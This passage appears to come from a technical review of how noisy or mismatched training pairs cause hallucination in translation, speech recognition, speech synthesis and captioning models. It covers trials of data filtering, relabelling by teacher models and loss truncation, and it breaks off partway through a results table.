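With half the data misaligned or raw, perfect filtering would have gained between 1.5 and 2.4 points. The real filters gained at most 0.4 points, and COMET made the model worse in all three cases. Filtering clearly succeeded only once, when LASER recovered almost the whole loss from 30% COMET-selected noise. LASER had no part in choosing those pairs, which may have helped.

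This trial measured only BLEU, which had hardly changed when noise made a model hallucinate in Raunak and colleagues' experiment. A filter's effect on BLEU may therefore not show whether it prevents hallucinations. Still, filters that barely detect partial mismatches would probably not prevent a model from learning them.

The audits of raw and filtered ParaCrawl suggest that filtering works much better on crude noise than on subtle errors. Copies and wrong-language pairs are easy to find, but pairs with altered names, dates or clauses are more likely to remain after filtering.

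### Filter by filter in speech recognition

*OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) tests how much filtering matters for a model like Whisper. It keeps Whisper's network design and changes only the data, replacing Whisper's unpublished dataset with an open counterpart built from 3 million hours of English audio and 17 million transcripts from the web.

All their comparisons started from about 2 million hours in which both the audio and the text appeared to be English. They tested three kinds of filter on a model with 39 million parameters. One removes transcripts that are mostly in capitals or mostly in lower case, a common sign that software wrote them. Another removes transcripts in which a line exactly repeats the one before it. The third compares the uploaded transcript with a machine-generated one and rejects whole recordings with a word error rate above 50%, then individual segments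 with a rate above 70%.

| Filter | Hours left | Average WER on 14 test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Language check only | 2,010,000 | 37.2% |
| No mostly upper-case or lower-case text | 1,368,000 | 32.4% |
| No repeated lines | 1,208,000 | 22.7% |
| No repeated lines or mostly upper-case text | 1,140,000 | 21.9% |
| No repeated lines, mostly upper-case or lower-case text | 944,000 | 22.6% |
| Comparison with a machine transcript | 909,000 | 20.7% |

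Discarding 40% of the data because of repeated lines lowered the error rate by 14.5 percentage points. Discarding 55% after a comparison with machine transcripts lowered it by 16.5 points.

The filters overlap. The check for upper and lower case reduced the error rate by 4.8 points when used alone. But once the repeated lines and upper-case transcripts were gone, removing the lower-case ones raised the rate by 0.7 points. The lower-case transcripts were apparently worth keeping by then, and Ngo and colleagues left them in their final dataset of about a million hours. Their final 39-million-parameter model had an error rate of 20.5%, close to the 20.1% of Whisper's smallest English model.

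Ngo and colleagues explain that repeated lines in the training data do damage because they can put the text out of step with the audio. Repeated lines might also cause repetitive loops in the output, and average error rates can't separate the two effects. A few loops can dominate an average, as they did in Zolkepli's test of a Malay version of Whisper. The 14.5-point gain could therefore come from slightly better recognition of nearly every clip, fewer loops on a small number of clips, or both. The filter comparison includes no count of loops or invented sentences and no test on recordings without speech.

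Comparing each label with a speech recogniser's transcript should be a good way to find subtitle credits and sign-offs paired with silence, because if the recogniser outputs nothing, every word of the label counts as an error. But a filter that used Whisper could accept a silent clip labelled "thanks for watching" as a perfect match, because Whisper might produce the same phrase.

A similar problem arises if a speech recogniser wrote the uploaded transcript. If it was trained on similar data to the filter's recogniser, the two may make the same mistakes, and the filter then counts their agreement as evidence that the label is right. The rules for letter case and repeated lines are useful partly because they find machine-written text without relying on another recogniser.

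### How strict a filter should be

A stricter filter removes more bad labels, but it also removes more correct labels for speech that is hard to recognise. Matsuura and Mimura (2026) measured this trade-off in *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, using 90,000 hours of Japanese speech from the web. They trained a recogniser on all 72 million clips, used it to transcribe the same clips, and compared its output with the labels.

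A quarter of the clips had a character error rate of 2.9% or less, so their labels were almost certainly right. Over 3 million clips, or about 4%, had a rate of 100% or more, and Matsuura and Mimura conclude that these labels did not reflect the speech at all.

Two of their examples show why the clips in between are difficult to judge. One label reads, in translation, "but where the knee bends", while the speaker says only "re the knee bends" because the clip starts in the middle of a word. The recogniser's output was "are the knee bends", and the resulting error rate of 25% correctly reflects the bad timestamp. In the other clip, the label correctly mentions a "lightly grilled sardine", but the recogniser output "starting" instead of "sardine", so the error rate of 11.5% is due entirely to the recogniser. A cut-off of 20% would reject only the first clip, but a cut-off of 10% would reject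 both.

The researchers continued training the model for 100,000 steps on the clips that passed the filter, using eleven different cut-offs. They tested the resulting models on lectures and interviews, on sentences read by volunteers, and on monologues recorded in noisy places. The best cut-off was between 20% and 40% on all three test sets and lowered the character error rate by up to 6.4% in relative terms. Cut-offs of 10% or lower helped much less, although they left the cleanest labels. The pattern was the same after further training on carefully transcribed speech of the same kind as the test speech.

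In another experiment, very strict filtering made recognition worse. For the noisy monologues, Matsuura and Mimura fine-tuned the model on the 500,000 clips that sounded most like the test recordings. When they chose from clips with an error rate of up to 30%, the model's own error rate fell from about 37% to 35.3%. When they accepted only clips whose label matched the recogniser's transcript exactly, it rose to 37.9%. Short, clear clips are more likely to match exactly, and they probably prepare the model poorly for speech recorded beside a road.

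The choice of similar clips also mattered. With the same 30% cut-off, the rate was 36.7% with 500,000 random clips and 35.3% with the similar ones. The model had already trained on all these clips in its first round, so part of the problem with unfamiliar speech was too little emphasis on the similar clips.

The filter relies on a model trained on the same faulty labels. Matsuura and Mimura argue that a model of this size can't memorise so many clips, so it will usually transcribe what is said. This should hold for labels that are wrong in different ways. The argument is less convincing for a sign-off that occurs thousands of times, because a model can learn to output that phrase whenever it is given silence, and its output will then match the bad labels.

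The trial measured only character error rates and used an encoder-only model, which the researchers chose partly because they expected it to hallucinate less. The most accurate cut-off for such a model may not be the best one for preventing invented text in a model like Whisper. A 40% cut-off keeps labels with several unspoken words, which might not hurt average accuracy but could train a decoder to add words.

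### Moderate filtering for generated speech

Text-to-speech models train on the same kind of pairs, but they produce speech from text. Mismatched pairs teach them to speak words that aren't in the text or to leave some out. For *Raon-OpenTTS*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) collected 615,000 hours of English speech in 240 million segments and tested how much of it to remove.

The researchers scored each segment in three ways: the word error rate between the given text and a transcript by a small version of Whisper, a model's estimate of how clean the recording sounds, and the proportion of the segment that contains speech. A combined filter averaged each segment's ranks on the three scores. The researchers removed either the worst 15% or the worst half of the segments and trained each model for the same number of steps.

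The table gives the word error rates of the generated speech on four tests. Each rate measures how much a recogniser's transcript of the speech differs from the text the model was supposed to read.

| Segments removed | Seed-TTS | CV3 | CV3, hard | Raon-OpenTTS-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.19% | 4.73% | 8.53% | 4.30% |
| Worst 15% by transcript match | 1.99% | 4.47% | 8.20% | 3.66% |
| Worst 50% by transcript match | 2.20% | 5.17% | 9.88% | 4.96% |
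| Worst 15% by combined rank | 2.00% | 4.25% | 8.14% | 4.46% |
| Worst 50% by combined rank | 2.32% | 5.01% | 7.56% | 4.83% |

Transcript match is the score most directly relevant to mismatched pairs. Removing the worst 15% of the data by this score lowered the error rate on all four tests. Removing half made the model perform worse on all four than it did with no filtering, though the difference on Seed-TTS was negligible.

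The combined filter gave less consistent results. Across ten measures, including sound quality and similarity to the intended voice, removing 15% of the data gave the best average rank of the nine options, 3.4, while removing half tied with no filtering at 4.9. But on the researchers' own benchmark, the unfiltered data gave a lower word error rate than either combined filter, and on the hard version of CV3, removing half did best.

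The 15% that the combined filter removed came unevenly from the different sources. The filter kept 97.7% of a collection of studio-quality audiobooks but only 48.2% of the part of another collection labelled "dirty". Stricter filtering would tilt the data further towards clean, read speech. That could make a recogniser more likely to hallucinate in use, since Atwany and colleagues found that recognisers fabricated more the further recordings were from such speech.

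Kim and colleagues did not measure hallucination, and they excluded the outputs most likely to contain it, which were all those with a word error rate above 100%. They reasoned that Whisper, which transcribed the speech, must have hallucinated in these cases. This may often be true, but a speech generator that repeats itself or adds sentences can also push the rate above 100%.

More than half of the collection consists of YouTube recordings transcribed by Whisper large-v3, and the filter checks these transcripts against the output of Whisper small. The two models come from the same developer and have similar training data, so they may produce the same false phrase for the same noise.

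### Vision-language models as filters for captions

Filtering with CLIP can remove captions that have nothing to do with the image, but it is much less reliable at catching captions with one wrong detail. Researchers have therefore turned to vision-language models, which take an image and a text as input and can generate a written assessment of how well they match.

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such models find errors. Ten models described images, five others generated images from text, and annotators checked whether each sentence matched its image. This produced 104,000 labelled sentences, of which about 16,800 were wrong. Each detector saw one sentence and its image at a time and gave a score from 0 to 100. The table shows each detector's AUC, for which guessing would again give 50%.

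| Detector | ShareGPT captions | GPT-4o captions | Llama 4 captions | Gemini 3 Pro captions | GPT-5 captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripletCLIP | 50.7% | 53.9% | 50.9% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 58.2% | 63.9% | 58.9% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 (109 billion parameters) | 80.8% | 67.8% | 59.9% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 80.7% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 78.4% | 60.4% | 69.8% |

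TripletCLIP, a version of CLIP trained specifically to recognize how the parts of a scene fit together, did little better than guessing. This matches the result for translation, where embeddings detected shuffled sentences but not partial mismatches. The large models did much better, especially on captions from ShareGPT, an older captioner that made mistakes in 26.6% of its sentences. Captions from stronger models contain fewer and subtler errors.

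Detectors were also poor at finding their own mistakes. Llama 4 scored 59.9% on its own captions, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0% on the same ones, so the errors were detectable. The gap was similar for GPT-4o's captions, 58.2% against 80.7%. Saito and colleagues also found that GPT-4o gave higher scores to its own wrong sentences than to Llama 4's.

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 54.2% on its own captions, apparently the most extreme case, is partly due to the captions themselves, since no other detector in the table scored above 60.4% on them. GPT-5, by contrast, detected its own errors better than most other models did. Models therefore differ in how well they detect their own errors, and the only fair way to measure this is to compare detectors on the same captions. These models are from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be better detectors, but newer captioners may also make errors that are harder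 to spot.

Saito and colleagues paired each sentence with a random image and measured the probability Llama 4 assigned to the sentence. On average, wrong sentences received a higher probability than correct ones. This helps to explain what detectors miss. A captioner that relies too much on language patterns describes what one would expect to see, and a detector that has learned similar patterns assigns that description a high probability. A low loss is therefore poor evidence that a caption is correct.

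The detectors were also biased toward sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were correct, and often missed wrong numbers and directions. Filtering a dataset with them would leave a disproportionate share of captions that misstate the number of people or the direction a dog is facing.

Even so, a mediocre detector can clean a dataset if it keeps only the pairs it rates highest. Saito and colleagues kept the 20% of sentences that Llama 4 rated highest, which cut the share of wrong sentences in GPT-4o's captions from 8.2% to 5.0%. But the filter discards 800 of every 1,000 sentences, and only about 72 of those are wrong. Filtering was more effective for weaker captioners, which produced more wrong sentences to remove.

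This measures hallucination in the training data, not in a model trained on it. The researchers tested a trained model on image search. After they fine-tuned CLIP on a million captions that Qwen3 had selected from 5 million, it found the right image for a text among its top five results 58.6% of the time on one test set, compared with 56.3% after fine-tuning on a random million. The improvement suggests that the selected captions match their images better, but it doesn't show whether a captioning model trained on them would invent fewer objects.

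### Training on what a filter keeps

A filter for web data must need little enough compute to run on millions of pairs. In *Trust the Model*, Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score 5,000 image–caption pairs from 1 to 10, with reasons, and reviewed the scores by hand. They then trained a small model, with 2 billion parameters, to reproduce these scores. It gave 3,500 of 20,000 web pairs a score of at least 9.

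The researchers trained one captioner on the 3,500 filtered pairs and another on all 20,000. Gemini compared their captions for 500 new images with a reference caption for each image. Although the first captioner had less than a fifth of the data, Gemini rated its caption better in 297 cases (59.4%), too many to be chance.

It is less clear why Gemini preferred those captions. The same Gemini model was used to train the filter, so the filtered data may have trained the captioner to write in a style that Gemini rates highly. The filtered captions were also more fluent by the researchers' measure, but fluent captions can still contain hallucinations. The trial did not include a human count of invented objects, which would have answered the question, or a captioner trained on 3,500 random pairs. Toibazar and colleagues warn that strict filtering may remove useful variety, since in the remaining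 40% of cases Gemini preferred the captioner trained on all the data.

A mismatched pair can also contain good text. *Data Metabolism* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Kuaishou prepared training data for Capybara-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The developers removed duplicates from over 38 million samples, then used the vision-language model Qwen2-VL to look for questions that did not fit their images. Some of these mismatches came from broken image links and others from errors in machine-generated questions.

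The developers discarded questions that contradicted the image. If a question was unrelated to the image but contained scientific knowledge, they removed the image and kept the question and answer as text. The model could then learn the science without learning to ignore images when answering.

The developers took a similar approach to questions that can be answered without an image. Three language models tried to answer each question from the text alone. If the models were consistently right, the developers classed the question as text-only and removed the image from 70% of such samples. A filter that removes only mismatched pairs would keep these pairs, since the image may fit the question well. But a model can answer correctly without using the image, so the pairs reward it for relying on language.

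The finished model scored 53.0 on HallusionBench, a test of hallucination in image understanding, compared with 50.6 for Qwen2-VL-7B, a model of similar size. This is one of the few hallucination scores in the literature on filtering, but it can't show that filtering helped, because the developers also added millions of samples, rewrote answers and trained the model to reason step by step. They tested only the answer-quality filter separately, and removing it lowered the average score over several groups of tasks from 69.1 to 67.7. They did not train a model with the mismatched images left in.

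Zhang and colleagues also report that vision-language models tended to overrate answers from models similar to themselves, as Saito and colleagues found for captions. Zhang's group used GPT-4 to judge the answers, many of which came from Qwen and InternVL models. Using an unrelated judge is a sensible precaution, although unrelated models can still rate the same wrong answer highly.

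## Trials of replacing web targets with model-written ones

A filter that rejects a pair discards the source along with the bad target. Developers can instead keep the source, whether a recording, a sentence or an image, and have a teacher model write a new target for it. A student model then learns from the new pairs. This method also puts the teacher's own errors into the data. Trials in all three fields suggest that a teacher removes scattered errors but passes on the ones it makes consistently.

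### How distillation changes the noise

Translation researchers call this method sequence-level distillation. The teacher translates each source x into a new target ỹ, usually with beam search, and the student minimises the ordinary loss with ỹ in place of the original target:

$$-\sum_{k} \log P(\tilde y_k \mid \tilde y_{<k},\, x;\, \theta_S)$$

where θ_S stands for the student's weights. Developers mostly use the method to make small, fast models from large ones.

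In back-translation, a model writes the source sentences instead of the targets. Developers take human-written sentences in the target language and have a model translate them into the source language, so any hallucination damages the source. This lets a translation model learn from text that nobody has translated.

Beam search rarely returns bad targets that are all different, but it can favour those that follow a pattern, so distillation can give a student cleaner or noisier data than its teacher had. In the experiment where copies rose from 10% of the training data to about 50% of the beam search output, a student trained on that output would get about five times as many copies as its teacher did.

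### Counting hallucinations in distilled data

Raunak and colleagues looked for this effect with the German–English models from their noise experiment. They had each model retranslate the 160,000 German sentences in their clean corpus of talks, then estimated the number of hallucinations automatically. Their estimator flags a translation only if it is among the 1% least similar to their sources by LASER score. The translation must also either appear for several different sources or contain a four-word phrase that repeats at least two more times than any four-word phrase in the source.

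| Targets | Targets shared by several sources | Estimated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 1,900 | 41 |
| Teacher trained without added noise | 2,310 | 120 |
| Teacher trained with unique-unique noise | 2,394 | 119 |
| Teacher trained with unique-repeat noise | 3,090 | 688 |
| Teacher trained with repeat-unique noise | 2,365 | 124 |
| Teacher trained with repeat-repeat noise | 2,411 | 136 |

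The estimator is crude. It can flag at most 1% of a corpus, or about 1,600 of these translations. It misses any fluent invention that occurs only once, so the low figure for unique-unique noise is weak evidence about that teacher. It also misses most looping translations. Three of the noisy teachers produced 24 to 30 of these, compared with 17 for the clean one, but at most two per teacher were in the lowest 1% for similarity.

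A shared target can also be correct, since several German sentences may all mean "thank you very much", so the rise from 41 to 120 is hard to interpret. The clean teacher produced 410 more shared targets than the original corpus contained, but the estimator flagged only 79 more. Much of the increase in shared targets may therefore come from the teacher repeating the same wording where human translators had varied it.

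The jump to 688 is more convincing. The unique-repeat teacher produced 780 more shared targets than the clean teacher, and the estimator flagged 568 more. We would expect this if the teacher sometimes returned one of the 21 noise sentences from its training data. But 688 is only 0.4% of the corpus, probably because the teacher had learned correct translations of the same talks.

Back-translation gave much higher counts. Raunak and colleagues had noisy English–German models translate a million English sentences from WMT, the same kind of text the noise came from. The estimator flagged 7,280 translations by the unique-repeat model and 5,009 by the unique-unique model, but only 3 and 12 by the other two. The true number for the unique-repeat model could be far higher, because the estimator could flag at most 10,000 translations, and the model gave about 176,000 sentences a translation it also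 gave for another sentence.

In back-translated data, these repeated sentences become sources, each paired with many unrelated targets. This repeat-unique pattern caused loops in translation when the model was given the same source again, but did little harm to speech recognition on new recordings. The damage to a student might therefore be smaller than the counts suggest. Raunak and colleagues did not train any students, so their experiment shows amplification in the data but not its effect on a new model.

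SMaLL100, a translation model distilled from M2M-100, hallucinated less than its teacher but repeated some of the teacher's toxic stock sentences.

### Several translations of each sentence

If a teacher's most likely output is wrong, its other outputs may still be right. Suppose it gives a stock sentence a probability of 20% and spreads the other 80% over many good translations, none above 5%. An exhaustive search for the most likely output always returns the stock sentence, but ten random draws include it only twice on average.

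In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained student models on up to ten translations of each source sentence. The teachers were two versions of NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages. The students had 65 million parameters, a twentieth as many as the smaller teacher. The researchers tested seven translation directions among English, Swahili, Igbo and Bambara, and compared beam search with several methods that sample from the more likely tokens.

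To look for hallucinations, the researchers turned each student model's translations and the human references into vectors and measured their similarity. They shuffled the references to see how similar unrelated sentences would be. In most translation directions, the student models trained on ten translations produced fewer outputs with similarity scores in the range typical of unrelated sentences than the student models trained on one.

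The exception was English to Bambara, where ten beam search translations led to more hallucinations than one did. The teacher was weak in this direction, scoring 30.9 out of 100 on chrF++, a measure of overlap with the reference, compared with 59.2 for English to Swahili. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that a weak teacher can produce few good translations, so a search for ten distinct ones also returns improbable and often bad sentences. Random draws avoid some of this because they can return the same good translation twice.

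The benefit of using several translations seems to come from their variety. In an English–Swahili test, a student trained only on the best of ten translations, as picked by an automatic quality score, did about as well as one trained on a single random draw. Training on all ten exposes the student to more openings and continuations, which may also make it less dependent on one particular sequence of earlier words.

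The study reports hallucination as similarity curves, not rates, and a very poor translation can score as low as an invented one. Its results support using several translations when developers distil a model. But it included no student models trained on the original web pairs, so it can't show whether the teacher's targets were better than the web's.

### Checking new transcripts against old ones

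Speech researchers have put more effort into checking the teacher model's output. In *Distil-Whisper*, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) used Whisper large-v2 to retranscribe 21,170 hours of speech from nine public datasets that already had transcripts. They dropped any clip where the word error rate between the two transcripts was above 10%, which removed 45.4% of the data. For the remaining clips, they trained on Whisper's transcripts because the formatting was consistent across datasets.

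The student model kept Whisper's entire encoder but only two of its 32 decoder layers. It learned from both the new transcripts and the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

Most of the filter's benefit came from removing the worst clips. In short training runs, the average word error rate was 13.4% without a filter. Dropping the 6.2% of clips with the greatest disagreement lowered it to 12.1%, and the stricter 10% cut-off lowered it to 11.4%. On datasets outside the training collection, the same 6.2% removal lowered the rate from 9.1% to 7.5%, and no stricter cut-off brought it below 7.3%. The worst clips probably include many where Whisper looped or invented text, and some where the original transcript was wrong.

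The table compares the finished student with its teacher on long recordings. It also includes the encoder-only wav2vec2.

| Model | Repeated five-word sequences | Inserted words | Substituted words | Deleted words | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 23,792 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 11.7% |
| Distil-Whisper large-v2 | 18,503 | 2.1% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 11.6% |
| wav2vec2 large | 7,971 | 4.8% | 18.9% | 4.6% | 28.3% |

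Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the student hallucinates less than its teacher. Insertions fell by more than a third, which makes this plausible, because an invented sentence consists mostly of inserted words. But ordinary errors also insert words, and speakers sometimes repeat themselves. The student substituted more words than the teacher, so it was not simply a more accurate model.

The fall in insertions could come from cleaner transcripts, from the much shorter decoder, or from both, because the researchers measured the filter's effect only on word error rates. The comparison also depends on the transcription procedure. Both models transcribed overlapping chunks separately, but the teacher's error rate fell to 10.4% with Whisper's own procedure, which works through a recording in order.

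### Lists of known hallucinations

*Granary* (Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection with few reliable transcripts for comparison. The researchers started with about 1.06 million hours of speech in 25 European languages, much of it from YouTube. They used Whisper large-v3 to transcribe the audio, including recordings that already had subtitles, which they considered unreliable.

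They first used a voice activity detector to find the parts with speech, and they discarded clips if Whisper detected the wrong language. They then rejected any transcript with repeated phrases, implausibly long words or a phrase from a list of Whisper's common hallucinations in the clip's language. The French list includes "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada", a subtitle credit for Canada's public broadcaster. They also removed transcripts with too many or too few characters for the length of the audio. After all the filtering, 60.7% of the hours remained.

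A phrase list can catch errors that two versions of Whisper would both make, but not inventions that occur only once, which made up about a third of the inventions in Barański and colleagues' test on sounds without speech. A list may also remove genuine speech. Koluguri and colleagues' lists include "Thank you very much", which people often say in the parliamentary debates that make up a large part of the collection.

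Stricter filtering gave similar accuracy with about 40% less data. A recogniser trained on 14,000 hours of Granary's English parliamentary speech had an average word error rate of 12.57% on a group of public tests, compared with 12.68% for one trained on 23,500 hours from MOSEL's version of the same debates. MOSEL's transcripts also came from Whisper, so this compares two ways of filtering Whisper's output, not model-written transcripts with original ones. Koluguri and colleagues did not measure hallucination.

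Zolkepli argues that filtering can also deprive the student of training on the recordings where the teacher failed. Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) apparently considered the filter insufficient. In *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, they trained a recogniser largely on Granary and added 36,000 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts, partly to counter hallucinations the recogniser might inherit from Whisper.

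### New captions for web images

For images, researchers call the method recaptioning. BLIP (2022) generated a new caption for each web image, then filtered out any caption, original or new, that did not match the image. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3, its 2023 image generator, mostly on model-written captions.

An early study, *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023), found that model-written captions are typically less noisy than web text and describe more of what is visible, but that a large set of them is less varied. Using both kinds gave a better combination of variety and fit to the images.

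*ALIP* (2023) trained one CLIP model on web captions and another on model-written captions, using 10 million images from LAION. With a small classifier trained on top of each, the model trained on model-written captions matched or beat the other on every dataset except one of cars. Without the classifier, it was clearly worse at matching images to category names. A likely reason is that web text often gives the exact car model, while a captioner may write only "a red car".

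*Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how model-written captions affect both hallucination and knowledge. The team, at the Chinese company Tencent, trained four copies of a vision-language model on 20 million images, giving each copy a different kind of caption. One kind came from Recap-DataComp-1B, an older collection of model-written captions. Another was written by Qwen2-VL-7B, an openly available model that the team used without changes. For its own collection, Hunyuan-Recap100M, the team first trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 43,408 captions that GPT-4o had written and people had reviewed, then trained it to prefer captions with fewer invented details.

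| Training captions | Output captions free of hallucination | HallusionBench score | Identification score, 20 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web alt-text | 68.4% | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 33.8% | 29.8 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 65.1% | 31.8 | 40.0 |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 73.9% | 35.5 | 43.8 |

The students' output contained hallucinations about as often as the captions they were trained on. In samples of 1,000 training captions, 29.7% of those from Recap-DataComp-1B and 77.9% of those from Hunyuan-Recap100M were free of hallucination. For the students trained on them, the figures were 33.8% and 73.9%. The two datasets covered different images, which weakens the comparison, but the 40-point gap between the students is hard to explain by the choice of images alone.

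Training on unmodified Qwen2-VL captions instead of alt-text raised the average score on 15 tests from 53.1 to 58.3, but slightly worsened both hallucination scores in the table. Recaptioning can therefore improve a model's general performance without reducing hallucination.

However, the alt-text figure probably overstates the model's accuracy. A caption fails this test if it contains a single invented detail, which favors models that write short captions. After instruction training, the alt-text model's pass rate fell to 39.3%, while the Qwen2-VL and Hunyuan students stayed at 66.2% and 71.9%. The instructions may have taught the alt-text model to write longer descriptions without teaching it to make them accurate.

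The identification scores show how much knowledge new captions can lose. With Recap-DataComp-1B, the scores were 26.6 for landmarks and 10.2 for festivals, compared with 36.8 and 26.7 for alt-text. A captioner can't supply a name it hasn't learned. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the captioner the alt-text along with the image. For the first training examples, they told GPT-4o to add a name from the alt-text only if the image supported it, which limits the damage from mismatched alt-text. Their student scored 45.3 on landmarks and 28.7 on festivals. The alt-text model did better on three of the 20 subjects, including medicine, where it scored 41.3 against 34.0.

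GPT-4o judged both the hallucinations and the identification test. It had also written the team's first training captions, so its judgements may have favoured the Hunyuan student. The team did not train a student on a mixture of raw and new captions, so the trial does not show whether mixing preserves more knowledge than giving the captioner the alt-text.

*OpenVision 2* (2025) also trains image encoders on captions that a model wrote with the alt-text as a hint. Raw alt-text performed worst of the three options it tested. Replacing it with model-written captions raised the score on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, from 51.8 to 56.9. According to the paper, the alt-text hint adds variety and knowledge, but its comparison of captions covers general ability, not hallucination.

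Stronger captioners reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Saito and colleagues found errors in 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences, the lowest rate among the ten captioners they tested. GPT-5's captions averaged 4.5 sentences, so if errors occurred independently, about 26% of captions would contain at least one error.

### Where a teacher's errors agree

A student can average out a teacher's errors if they vary from one input to the next, but not if the teacher makes the same error on every input of a certain kind. Suppose 60% of silent clips on the web are transcribed with the same sign-off and the other 40% have correctly blank transcripts. A teacher that has learned these proportions and always outputs the most likely text will put the sign-off on every silent clip. Relabelling would then raise the error rate on silent clips from 60% to 100%, even if it improved the transcripts of nearly all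 the speech.

Captioners have similar weak spots. Most of those that Saito and colleagues tested made more mistakes on illustrations and images containing text than on buildings and scenery. Recaptioning more illustrations and images containing text would give a student model more examples of the same mistakes.

Outside information helps only if it doesn't have the same fault as the teacher model. In Distil-Whisper, the original transcripts served as a check on the teacher's output, and alt-text can supply names that a captioner doesn't know. In translation, the teacher often works on text that has no human translation to compare with its output. Developers can still score the output with a separate model, as Koluguri and colleagues did when they used a language model to translate Granary's transcripts into English.

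Even when the model-written targets are correct, the information lost by using them also differs between the three fields. A clear recording has few acceptable transcripts, so using an accurate recogniser's output loses little. A translation model replaces many possible wordings with one, though generating several translations per sentence can partly restore the variety. A captioning model may leave out facts that nobody could work out from the image, and generating more captions of the same image won't recover them.

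Relabelling is also least reliable where web targets are worst. Small languages tend to have the poorest web pairs, and teacher models translate them badly, as the Bambara results show. Silent recordings have the same problem, since Whisper is most likely to output text that was never spoken when there is nothing to transcribe.

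## Trials of discounting or correcting noisy targets during training

Developers can also keep a noisy pair and change how much the model learns from it. Some methods ignore a target, or some of its words, if the model gives them a low probability. Others mix the target with the model's own prediction, or give the model a measure of how well each pair matches. In translation, these methods can recover part of the accuracy lost to noise, but the simplest ones sometimes reduce accuracy for languages with little data. Few trials have counted hallucinations.

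### Dropping the targets with the highest loss

Kang and Hashimoto designed loss truncation to limit the influence that log loss gives to rare, invalid targets. Training starts in the ordinary way on all the data, because early losses reveal little about quality and even a bad target can teach fluent language. The method then keeps a histogram of the losses on the latest 10,000 examples and finds the cut-off that a chosen fraction of them exceed. From then on, it uses the loss

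$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = \begin{cases} -\log P(y \mid x) & \text{if this is below the cut-off} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An example with zero loss does not change the weights. The method recalculates the cut-off every 10,000 examples, so a target dropped at one stage can affect training again later.

In a trial on news headlines, the researchers sampled several headlines for each article and chose one at random from the most probable tenth. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information appeared in the article. The average rating was 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search and 3.63 for the original headlines, many of which include facts missing from the article.

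Choosing among the most probable headlines also favours safe ones, so this result does not isolate the effect of truncation. Without that selection, truncation raised a human-rated quality score from 0.58 to 0.70, but the study includes no factual accuracy rating for this version.

### When good and bad targets have similar losses

Loss truncation works only if noisy targets have higher losses than clean ones. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) tested this on five datasets for summarising or simplifying text. It counted a target as noisy if it contained a name, number, date or, in the medical datasets, a medical condition that was missing from the source. After one pass through the data, noisy targets had higher average losses in all five datasets, but the losses overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate the two groups. In XSum, a set of BBC articles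 with one-sentence summaries, the average loss was 0.049 for noisy targets and 0.043 for clean ones.

They then tried a cut-off based only on the losses for such names and numbers, which they call entities. They also tried deleting, before training, every target sentence with an unsupported entity. The table shows the share of outputs that contained an unsupported entity.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Truncation by entity loss | Unsupported sentences deleted |
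|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical abstracts) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| ASSET (general sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% |
| XSum (news) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% |

Loss truncation helped on every dataset, but only slightly on XSum. Unsupported entities in XSum had a lower average loss than supported ones (0.95 against 1.35), so a cut-off based on entity loss tends to discard the wrong summaries. The starting model had already been trained on XSum and may have learned the unsupported names. On Cochrane, the entity cut-off reduced unsupported entities most, but it also lowered a score for overlap with the reference summaries from 37.6 to 21.8.

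Dropping single words discards less text than dropping whole targets. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) applied loss truncation to individual tokens in the second half of training. The summaries became more factual, and the model still rephrased its sources instead of copying them.

### Dropping words when the model is confident of another

A correct word can have a high loss simply because several other words would do equally well. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, therefore look at the probabilities of all the words in the vocabulary. Their error norm is the distance between the model's prediction and a prediction that gives the target token a probability of 1:

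$$\lVert p - \mathrm{onehot}(y_k)\rVert_2 = \sqrt{(1-p_{y_k})^2 + \sum_{v \neq y_k} p_v^2}$$

Suppose the target word has a probability of 5%. If 19 other words also have 5% each, the norm is √(0.95² + 19 × 0.05²), or about 0.97. If one other word has the remaining 95%, the norm is √(0.95² + 0.95²), or about 1.34. The log loss is 3.0 in both cases, but a cut-off of 1.3 on the norm would drop only the second. An untrained model spreads its probability over many words, which gives every token a norm close to 1, so a fixed cut-off drops almost nothing until the model makes confident predictions.

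Li and colleagues added untranslated copies to a clean corpus of a million English–French pairs, in amounts up to half its size. The table gives the BLEU scores.

| Copies added | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Error-norm truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.5 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
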